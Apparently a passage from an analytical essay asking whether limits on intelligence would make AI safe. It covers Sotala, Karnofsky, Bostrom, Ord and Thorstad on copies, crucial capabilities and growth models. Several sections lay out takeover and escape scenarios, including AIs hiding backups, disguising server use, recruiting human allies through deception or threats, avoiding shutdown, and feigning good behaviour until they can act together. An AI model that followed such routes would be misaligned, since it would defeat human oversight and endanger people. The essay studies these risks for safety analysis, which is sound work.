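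Suppose the pinball player could also control the ball, using a device that measured it and corrected its path to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the device would then reduce it again. That precision is enough to predict about three bounces, but the repeated corrections could keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as the device worked.

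This reply is good, but it holds only under certain conditions. The device has to touch the ball, and vibration works only for someone who can shake the pivot. No one can act on the atmosphere with comparable control. Control also ends when contact ends, because the errors immediately start growing again. In a conflict, other people are pushing on the same system, and if they can respond faster, they may cancel each push with much less intelligence than it took to plan it. Steering a system therefore makes access to it more important.

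The last reply to the narrower claim about regularities is that nobody has shown that people have found all the usable ones. Critics add that there is no principled reason to expect that few remain. That depends on a prior, the probability someone assigns before looking at the evidence, and an objector with a different prior could fairly ask for more. Forecasters have been extending how far ahead they can predict the weather by about a day per decade, so people had not found all the usable regularities in weather a few decades ago. But past discoveries don't show how many are left. The reply is enough to answer someone who claims that chaos guarantees safety, since that person needs to know that few regularities remain, but it doesn't establish that many do.

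### Sotala's review of expertise

Human experts provide evidence about skill in an unpredictable world. In his 2017 review *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala used research on expertise to ask how far machines could outdo people. He was responding in part to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. An early draft (Sotala 2016) quotes Lawrence's view that beyond some point the future becomes "too misty to compute", and that this limits how intelligent any decision can be.

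According to Sotala, experts use a large stock of learned patterns to judge what to expect and how to respond. In one of his examples, a fire crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left, because the main fire was in a basement he did not know about. He had not predicted the collapse, but noticing that the fire wasn't behaving as he expected was enough for him to get the crew out in time.

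People can learn such patterns only if the same signs tend to precede the same outcomes, and if they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both advantages, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly lack them and, even with long experience, do little better than novices. Sotala also reports that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agree that a field can be very uncertain and still reward skill, as poker and warfare do. In poker, the best player loses many hands but comes out ahead over an evening.

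Sotala then considers two parts of expertise separately. One is mental simulation, or imagining how events will unfold. People can usually handle only about three causes and six steps at a time, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables. He describes a professor who used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to forecast fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less sophisticated experts could name only two of these factors and relied mostly on ideology. Sotala infers that a few extra variables might bring large gains. But this is a single case, and if three variables were nearly enough, thousands more might add very little.

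The other part is pattern recognition. By the time of the review, programs could use people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. How predictable something is therefore depends partly on who is predicting it and with what tools. Sotala expects that machines could make predictions in some fields where people now find it hopeless to try.

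Like Chalmers, Sotala doubts that people are near the limit, and he too argues from a prior. The width of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs restrict human intelligence, and neither constraint is related to the point at which more intelligence stops being useful. He also cites a long study of exceptionally able young people in the United States, in which higher ability still helped at the top of the human range, at least in academic careers. Within the top 1 per cent of ability, about 3 per cent of the highest quarter later won tenure at a leading American university, against 0.4 per cent of the lowest quarter.

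Sotala concludes that an AI could not make one master plan that allows for every possibility, but might adapt to events faster than its human opponents. In the early draft, Sotala went further and wrote that the limits of prediction do not seem to be "much of a meaningful upper bound" on AI. In the revised abstract, Sotala dropped that sentence and wrote only that AI could "substantially improve on human intelligence". The more modest wording suits the evidence better, since nearly all of the evidence comes from studies of people.

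### Which harmful plans need long forecasts

Suppose a system wanted to bring down a government ten years from now by planting one rumour today and doing nothing more. It would have to forecast a decade of politics, including how millions of people would react to one another. In forecasting tournaments, accuracy on political events falls towards chance three to five years ahead. A machine might be able to forecast somewhat further, but a plan like this would probably fail whoever made it, because political events are chaotic.

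Someone breaking into a computer network, by contrast, tries something, finds out within seconds or minutes whether it worked, and then chooses the next step. A fraudster working by message gets feedback with every reply, and a system trying to accumulate money or run more copies of itself could check its progress daily. Each is like the pinball device that corrects the ball after every bounce. It needs to predict only as far as its next chance to correct a mistake, even if the campaign lasts for years.

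Other plans require predicting only averages. Someone who releases a contagious disease doesn't have to know who will infect whom, as long as each case leads to more than one other on average. The planner would have little chance to correct mistakes after the release, so would probably need slow laboratory experiments beforehand to get the disease right.

Chaos gives the most protection against plans that have to work the first time. If a failed attempt to seize power would lead people to shut the system down, it can't learn by failing in public. It would have to predict how soldiers, officials and other machines would respond to something they had never faced. It could still rehearse parts of the plan in private, or wait for a crisis that someone else causes. Sotala notes that expert forecasters have shown no ability to predict attacks like those of 11 September 2001, but could predict some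 of the consequences, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with military action. A system that waited for a crisis could exploit it with a forecast of days or weeks.

Defenders can use short feedback loops too. They don't need to predict a machine's whole campaign if they can detect each step and respond before the next one. An intruder that needs a new instruction every hour is vulnerable if defenders can cut its connection within minutes. If they take a week to notice it, the limits on long-range forecasting will help them very little.

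## Why a system no cleverer than people could still be dangerous

A machine about as intelligent as people could still outdo them in several ways. One is speed, which can decide a contest between an intruder and the people defending a network. Someone who thinks the ceiling on intelligence is low therefore still has to consider how else machines could differ from people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better. A limit on intelligence near the human level would rule out quality superintelligence, but the other two forms could still greatly exceed people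 at most intellectual tasks, even if no single mind in them reasoned better than a clever person.

### What could differ if intelligence did not

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that computer hardware is already faster than the brain and keeps getting faster. A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as a person's would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. Vinge's prisoner relied on this kind of advantage.

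Thinking faster shortens only the part of a task that consists of thinking. Suppose a research project takes one person 150 days, 100 spent thinking and 50 waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast would need 51 days. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 days of thinking have to happen in order, because each step builds on the last, while helpers could share the other 80. A thousand copies thinking at human speed would then need about 70 days. Neither more speed nor more copies could bring the total below the 50 days of waiting. On a task with hardly any waiting, such as searching a program for security holes, the faster machine would be nearly 100 times as quick as a person.

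Machines also don't need sleep or holidays. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year works 1,920 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a machine working nonstop at human speed would do about four and a half times as much.

The remaining differences belong to Bostrom's collective form. One is that an AI can be copied exactly, which Gwern illustrated with AlphaZero. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* mentions that an AI could make extra copies of itself to work on a task or to serve as backups. Backups matter for safety because deleting one copy may achieve nothing.

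Copies of an AI system can pool what they learn. Developers already train large models this way. Many copies process different examples, and the computers average the corrections calculated from each copy's errors and apply the same update to every copy, so each benefits from examples it never saw. AI systems mostly don't learn this way during use, though they can share written notes.

Pooling also affects one of the ceilings on Ord's list, the limit set by training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI trained to imitate people learns from nearly everything they have written, so it could draw on more knowledge than any individual has and carry out its plans faster. The paper adds that the ability to replicate itself might be enough, on its own, to take such a system past human capabilities. This is a good argument that imitation would not cap a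 whole system at the level of one person, but it applies less to tacit skills that nobody has written down, which were Ord's main example.

Coordination is harder to assess. A thousand people can form 499,500 pairs, which is one reason companies have managers and departments. Copies of a program would start with the same knowledge and could exchange complete records of their work, so they might need fewer meetings. They would still have to divide up the work, and their goals could diverge even though they started from the same program.

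### How many copies the training computers could run

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the collective advantage in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines that around 2036 developers build an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. He asks whether such AIs could defeat people if they turned against them, leaving aside why they might.

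His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes vastly more computing than running it. Once training ends, the same computers are free to run copies. He adapts two figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

- Training the system takes 10³⁰ operations. This is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of what will be available in 2036.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a tenth of her central estimate.

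The computing that went into training could therefore run the system for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years. Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million, which means 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If each copy works around the clock, it is equivalent to nearly 1.4 billion people with ordinary jobs.

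The number of copies of the system that could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took a year, the computers used for it could run about 300 million copies. If it took 100 days, there must have been more computers, and they could run over a billion. Karnofsky expects the total to grow from there, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run themselves more cheaply.

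If each copy needed more computation to run, there would be fewer copies. Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second gives about 30 million copy-years, and the top of his range, 10¹⁷, gives about 300,000, roughly the staff of one very large company. This range probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because a bigger model usually needs more computation both to run and to train, and the estimate depends only on the ratio between those two amounts. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, also lists computers left over from training as a reason the number of digital minds might grow quickly.

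Developers seldom publish how much computing they use to train their largest models, so 10²⁷ operations is a round guess for a leading training run in 2026. By Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run one copy, that is enough for about 300,000 copy-years, a thousandth of his total. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues report in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If that continued, training runs would reach 10³⁰ operations, enough for Karnofsky's total, around 2031, earlier than he assumed.

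Running each copy may also take less computation than Karnofsky assumed. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number used in its calculations) for each word or fragment of a word it produces. With 100 billion active parameters and 50 fragments a second, that comes to 10¹³ operations a second, which would allow about 3 million copies to run for a year. However, these would be copies of a 2026 model, and people still have to help such models with many longer tasks. Far fewer agents are known to have acted together. In one incident in 2026, hundreds joined an attack that nobody had asked for, which is a few millionths of Karnofsky's population.

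Genewein and colleagues estimate how much effective computing capacity could grow over a decade. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from better algorithms, and round the product down to tenfold growth a year. After ten years, capacity would be ten billion times larger, so for every copy that can run today, there could be more copies than there are people. They warn that the uncertainty also compounds. More capable systems might need much more computing per copy, and developers might use most of the new capacity for research instead of running models.

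Critics of Karnofsky's scenario doubt that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year, though they mostly don't dispute the arithmetic. A manager could perhaps set a million drones to watch a city, but a million researchers would need job descriptions, supervisors and some way to avoid undoing each other's work. New designs would also need prototypes, factories, trials and regulatory approval before they earned much. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly regard the number of copies as a poor measure of what the copies could achieve, since coordination may be unreliable and copies share weaknesses.

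Politics could also disrupt this scenario. At 2021 prices of roughly a dollar for 10¹⁷ operations, Karnofsky's training run would have cost ten trillion dollars. Even after large price falls, a government might well be paying for it, and rival governments might try to steal or sabotage the system. The spare computers might then be used for military work. This makes the outcome harder to predict but no safer, since a fortified research site with its own power supply would make it easier for AIs to avoid being shut down if they wanted to.

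The criticisms weaken the inference from the number of copies to their power, since 300 million badly organised copies might achieve less than a good company. But the estimate leaves a wide margin. Copies only a thousandth as useful as Karnofsky assumed would still do the work of 300,000 capable people. The estimate doesn't show that they would win, however. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own argument, from the initial failure through its spread to people's failure to stop it or recover. Karnofsky's number supports a claim about how much work the copies could do, but most of the later steps depend on what the copies have access to.

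### A danger threshold that depends on the surroundings

Sotala addressed this dependence in the chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several routes would be enough. In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) explains that earlier writers had mostly considered a single story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Critics could fairly object that this story had too many specific details, so Sotala asked which abilities an AI would actually need to cause a catastrophe.

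Superintelligence worries people because it would include whatever abilities a takeover requires. An AI that had those abilities but was mediocre at everything else would be just as worrying. Sotala calls them "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but adds that there are probably others. A system need only be good enough at the crucial capabilities, so it could be dangerous even if some people are right that nothing can be superintelligent because intelligence has many dimensions.

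How capable an AI must be to pose a major risk depends on its surroundings. In biological warfare, it depends on how well the world can defend itself against disease. Some positions require no special skill, since whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. D, the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous, could therefore fall without any change in the AI or its access, for instance if a government neglected its vaccine stocks.

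Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Sotala also considers a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning ten million or more deaths. An AI that attacked too early and lost could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and the disorder afterwards might make it harder for governments to cooperate against the next hostile AI.

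Competition is one reason an AI might act before it was strong enough to win. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding today and would have a 40 per cent chance next year, but there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival acts first and shuts it out. Waiting then gives it a 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, chance of success, so acting now is slightly better. An AI might also want much less than world domination, such as enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned systems of moderate ability, and several of these systems attack because each expects its chances to get worse.

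People may also give an AI access voluntarily. Sotala lists five reasons why developers might release one on purpose: profit or competition, crime or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation, such as a dying person's hope that it will find a cure. An AI could also be in charge in practice while officially confined. If it had advised a company for years and never been wrong, few managers would risk their jobs by ignoring it. In the earlier post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala describes a loop in which AI's growing share of the economy increases the incentive to develop it further and give it more control.

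Sotala's account makes it much harder to claim that C lies below D, because the objector has to defend the claim for every crucial capability. But it doesn't establish the opposite, because Sotala gives no probabilities for the scenarios, and a long list of routes adds little if each one is very unlikely or if the same safeguard would block most of them.

### Narrow tools and the risks people have already made

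Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wanted to make a new biological weapon would need only an AI with strong biological abilities, not general intelligence, and that much the same applies to large cyberattacks. In both cases, a person could supply whatever the AI lacked. AI systems have tended to be very good at some things and poor at others, so the article predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

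*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which researchers took a narrow AI system built to design medicines and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. The system was nothing like a mind with plans. The molecules were only predictions, though, and someone would still have had to obtain the ingredients, make the chemicals and find a way to spread them. The study shows that a tool can make one difficult step easy, but how much closer that brings a mass killing depends on how hard the other steps are.

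In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions. He calls a world vulnerable if there is some level of technology at which civilisation would almost certainly be devastated by default. In such a world, the number of people able to cause a disaster would matter far more than how intelligent any of them were, and a helpful but quite limited AI could increase that number.

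Transformer concedes that the narrow-tool argument doesn't cover every risk, because some, such as loss of control, do depend on general AI. Sotala's crucial capabilities make the division between those risks and others less sharp, but a drug-design program doesn't hide from its operators or copy itself to a rented server. The argument therefore shows that limited AI could contribute to mass death, but leaves open whether it could take power.

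Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of its own species. *Homo sapiens* took roughly 290,000 years to develop agriculture and another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without creating a comparable threat. Klotz calls this the "existential risk paradox" and thinks that even a well-aligned general AI would face it, because the ability to change the world tends to exceed the ability to predict the results.

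Some of the evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks. Klotz compares one species with whole lineages such as sharks, but most individual shark species have died out, as have most species in other lineages. One study Klotz cites found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, but that is because they breed slowly, and a program that can copy itself in minutes doesn't have that problem. Humans are also the only species known to have human intelligence, and they have not died out. Klotz accepts that the 300,000 years humans have existed is far too short to settle the matter.

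The argument about limits requires a much weaker claim than Klotz's thesis. Humans built nuclear weapons, so a ceiling at human-level intelligence wouldn't put the means of mass death out of reach. An objector can reply that building them took thousands of scientists, large factories and the resources of a state, so D is still far away for a lone human-level mind. That is right, which is why it matters so much how many copies of a system there are and what they can access.

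Bostrom thinks human intelligence would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on a chapter of his book. But he is imagining a "wise singleton", a patient and internally coordinated actor with no opponents. An AI on Earth would have billions of opponents, so we can infer little from his claim about a conflict with people.

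### Could people withhold what such a system needs?

AIs need electricity, chips and buildings, and people run the industries that supply them. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would recognise this and try to preserve humanity, since people would be as essential to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. It would need a fully automated economy to do without people, and that is a long way off.

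AI's dependence on human workers is a fairly strong reason to doubt that it would cause extinction early on. A human-level system that killed everyone before robots could run the mines and chip factories would soon stop working too. It might still kill everyone by mistake, or because its aims didn't require it to survive, but it would have a good reason not to. The dependence is a much weaker reason to doubt that people could lose control of AI. Rulers have always depended on farmers, and many have governed them without their consent. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could earn money online, rent servers through human allies, and recruit those allies with threats, deception or genuine promises. They would need enough people willing to do business with a customer they never meet, but not an automated economy. AIs would also need people less as companies automated more of their work.

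People might instead step in before things went that far. Swoboda and colleagues set out this argument as a series of checkpoints at which people could decline to build a dangerous AI, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of automating the economy, keep it away from weapons, or shut it down if it becomes a threat. They are not convinced by the checkpoints that come after the AI is built, because a superintelligence could get resources by hacking, hide backups around the world and anticipate any attempt to stop it.

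That reply assumes an intellect far beyond ours, so it doesn't answer the objection for a system no cleverer than people. Such a system would make mistakes, and competent investigators might catch it, as they catch human criminals. Karnofsky's own reply doesn't need superintelligence. He expects AIs to behave well while companies spread them through the economy, much as rebels hold off until enough of them can rise together. Meanwhile, some AIs might set up a headquarters on property that officially belonged to a human ally, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. He thinks there would probably be warning signs, but people can go from peace to civil war very quickly.

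Keeping the number of AIs small might not be enough either. Karnofsky describes a world full of computers on which people have chosen not to run human-level AI as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single escaped copy could break into a few servers, recruit some helpers and make money to rent more servers. This is plausible, but many things would have to go right for the AI, and Karnofsky calls his account of how AIs could avoid shutdown speculative. The chance for people to intervene remains a serious objection to the argument that human-level systems could be dangerous, particularly where someone monitors large purchases of computing.

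It is hard to rely on developers to decide against building the system, for reasons that don't depend on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues point out that developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and that competition gives them reasons to play down the risks. No leading developer joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. They might act differently after a serious scare, but a system that seems no cleverer than a good employee may not cause one until there are a great many copies.

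The remaining hope is that if many rival companies and governments have their own AIs, no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate against them. He adds in a footnote that they could coordinate in many ways, for instance by opening email accounts. But the objector doubts that the AIs would have a reason to trust each other, and being able to communicate by email would not give them one. Copies of the same program can receive different instructions and end up working for opposing owners, and Naam's doubts about swarms of agents also apply here. Karnofsky has therefore answered the objection only for AIs that already share an aim.

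Sotala's argument about competition shows that disagreement is dangerous too. Rivals that distrust each other are less likely to take over the world together, but each has more reason to act early, when its attack would probably fail and might still kill millions. Shared weaknesses are more helpful to defenders, because a trick that exposes or disables one copy of a program will often work on the others. But such a trick will often work on the defenders' own copies as well. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that essential institutions that depend on the same models may fail together.

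## Mathematical models of growth under limits

Several writers have used equations to model how fast AI could improve and where it would stop. These models show what follows from a set of assumptions, which is sometimes surprising, but they can't show where the real limit is, because the modeller either leaves the limit out or chooses its value.

### Growth as a power of present ability

Ord starts from an equation common in recent models of recursive self-improvement:

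dA/dt = kAʳ

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is a measure of an AI's ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k is a constant, and r sets how much present ability helps with further improvement. If r is 0, ability rises by the same amount every year. If r is ½, it grows with the square of time, and if r is 1, it grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

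Economists build r out of two effects. Researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances, at a rate that Ord writes as β. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that A measures its efficiency, meaning how much research a fixed stock of computers can do. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers as well, and the two effects combine to give

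r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2. If we swap the two values, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

Ord points out that this is really a model of an explosion in labour, since the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. Someone who thinks intelligence stops near the human level therefore can't dismiss the model for that reason.

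The equation also has no ceiling, whatever the value of r. Even with r = −1, where every gain makes the next one harder, ability grows with the square root of time and eventually passes any level. Ord calls this a by-product of the simple formula, because it is easy to write other equations in which growth stops. Chalmers's shrinking gains, which never added up to more than about 21 per cent, are one example. So an objector has to show not only that returns diminish, but that they diminish fast enough to stop growth, which doesn't happen in the power law at any value of r.

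### Generation time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in steps, each of which takes time. Ord therefore writes the ability after the next step as the present ability plus a gain that depends on it:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If every step takes at least a fixed amount of time, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can't become infinite by then, however quickly f grows.

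Ord proves that ability reaches infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Generation times of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to one year, so infinitely many generations would fit into that year. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If generation times shrink as 1/n, ability doesn't become infinite at any date, even if each round multiplies it by 2ᴬ, which soon produces numbers too long to write down. If generation times shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, ability does become infinite at some date, even if round n adds just 1/n to it.

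Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could approach zero. An AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but developing better methods for a model's main training takes months, and building a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably stop producing gains unless the slow improvements happened too.

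A minimum generation time is a good argument against infinite growth, which hardly anyone expected, but a weak one against very large growth. Suppose each round adds the square of present ability and takes six months. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in two and a half years. These gains are unrealistically large, but the example shows that ability can still grow enormously when each generation takes a minimum time. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast, because a decade's progress would then take a year. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times.

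### Adding a ceiling

Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. Generation time falls towards machine speed, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
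4. Ability gets close to a ceiling, and growth slows until it stops.

The third and fourth phases together follow a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. Its equation is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/C),

where C is the ceiling. While A is far below C, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As A approaches C, the bracket shrinks to zero.

Suppose that ability starts at 1, the human level, and would double every four months without a ceiling. (These figures are illustrative, not a forecast.) With a ceiling of C, ability reaches half the ceiling after 4 × log₂(C − 1) months. This takes about 13 months for a ceiling of 10 and about 40 months for a ceiling of 1,000, so making the ceiling a hundred times higher only about triples the time.

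Early measurements would reveal a low ceiling but not a high one. After a year, ability would be 4.7 with a ceiling of 10, 7.9 with a ceiling of 1,000, and 8 with no ceiling. No existing test of AI is precise enough to tell 7.9 from 8. Ord argues more generally that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because growth that is slow in one range can become faster in another.

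The effect of a ceiling on safety depends on the danger threshold, D, which isn't in the growth equation, so the same curve can support either side of the argument. If D is 5, a system with a ceiling of 1,000 crosses it after a little over nine months and a system with a ceiling of 10 after nearly thirteen, so the much lower ceiling delays the danger by less than four months. If D is 20, the system with the lower ceiling never reaches it, while the other does after about 17 months.

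The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, for example, argues that growth will be S-shaped because AI will soon run short of computing, better algorithms and data, and because experiments are slow and the world is hard to predict. It puts the upper limit at about the level of a very intelligent person who remembers everything people know. A commenter agrees about the S-shape but expects the curve to level off far above the human level. They disagree only about C, and knowing that the curve is S-shaped doesn't help settle its value.

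A figure such as "ten times the human level" also needs a scale, and there is no agreed one. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. The rating is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Some measures can even go to infinity without a dramatic improvement. If a machine stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its score only rises to 100 per cent.

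### The case for strong diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He doubts that its growth could last long enough for that. He cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks growth like this is so unusual that its advocates need very strong evidence, and that they haven't supplied it.

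World population shows how such projections can fail. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

One of Thorstad's main reasons for expecting AI to slow down is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. In computer chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, continued only because companies spent far more on research.

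Under Ord's formula, the history of chips is compatible with an explosion, even though Thorstad is right that ideas got harder to find. Forty-three years at that pace is about 21 doublings. Research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling made the next require only about 14 per cent more research. If AI did the research, and each doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, labour would grow much faster than the difficulty. β would be only about a fifth of λ, so r would be above 1 and progress would speed up.

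This calculation leaves out the factories that must make each new chip before AI can run on it. It also measures chip capacity, and Thorstad can fairly reply that capacity isn't intelligence. A forum digest of his paper, *Summary*, reports that he makes this reply to Bostrom, who had suggested that AI's intelligence might double every 18 months along with hardware. Thorstad argues that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. If each further gain takes a much larger multiple of computing, β is higher than one would estimate from the chip figures, and the explosion may well not happen.

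Even so, the level of intelligence that Thorstad doubts AI will reach is far above D on most accounts. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it will grow several orders of magnitude beyond it. Someone could accept nearly everything he says about growth and still worry about a large number of human-level systems.

An earlier paper by the information scientist Sebastian Benthall gives a simple equation for the slowdown. In Bostrom's model, the growth of intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls "recalcitrance". Effort rises with intelligence because the system works on itself. If resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, supposes that resistance also rises with intelligence, as it would if the system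 used up the easy improvements first:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

I is intelligence, and a, b, c and d are positive constants. As I becomes large, b and d stop mattering and the growth rate settles at a/c. Intelligence then rises by a fixed amount each year instead of exploding. Benthall concludes that the risk of catastrophe would be much lower. A catastrophe would certainly come more slowly, giving people longer to react. But linear growth has no upper limit either. A system that started at human level and gained the same amount again each year would be ten times as intelligent as a person after nine years.

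Benthall then asks how an AI could improve its predictions, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations were perfect, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but without data it would have no intelligent way to choose them. It could also collect better data, which has no known limit but requires contact with the world. An AI therefore couldn't become a much better predictor just by rewriting its own code, and Benthall thinks policy should focus on data access and storage.

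This is a sound point about an isolated machine. The argument is weaker for a system with an internet connection and money to rent computers, because such a system could use the two routes that Benthall leaves open. He also doesn't estimate how far present systems are from perfect calculation or the best use of their hardware. He accepts that his reasoning is "not a decisive argument" against an explosion.

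### Bottlenecks in AI research

Ord's formula for r assumed that more AI researchers could always make progress on a fixed stock of computers. But researchers use computers to run experiments, and a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Economists describe this problem using the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how easily one input can replace another.

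Suppose labour and computing matter equally at first, and AI then makes labour 1,000 times as plentiful while computing stays the same. In the standard formula, if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2, research output rises about 266-fold. If it is ½, output doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour would get it past double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing were substitutes, so AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computers. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two were complements, so a shortage of computers would hold back progress. These results are weak evidence because they come from only four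 companies and the two models give opposite answers.

Even complete automation of AI research may not be enough for an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that AI systems can speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or the computing used for training. It derives a condition for acceleration in each of its models from the elasticities, and notes that some writers have instead treated full automation as sufficient. Ord's formula shows why a separate condition is needed, since growth would be slower than exponential if β were larger than λ, even if AI did all the research.

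A shortage of computers slows AI improvement but doesn't determine how capable AI eventually becomes, as long as developers keep buying more. The shortage is most relevant to predictions of an intelligence explosion within weeks, because nobody can build a chip factory that quickly.

### Luuk's model of intelligence, knowledge and access

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, thinks a similar bottleneck applies to anything that people or machines have to learn by experiment. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides a system's power to affect the world, which he calls competence, into three parts:

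competence = (intelligence × knowledge × access) + (knowledge × access) + access

Luuk calls access "control" and scores each factor from 0 to 1. The first part covers new discoveries, and the second covers following known procedures, which takes little intelligence. The third covers the harm that anyone with enough authority can do, such as an ordinary leader who inherits an autocratic state. Luuk illustrates the importance of knowledge with Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity without two thousand years of other people's results.

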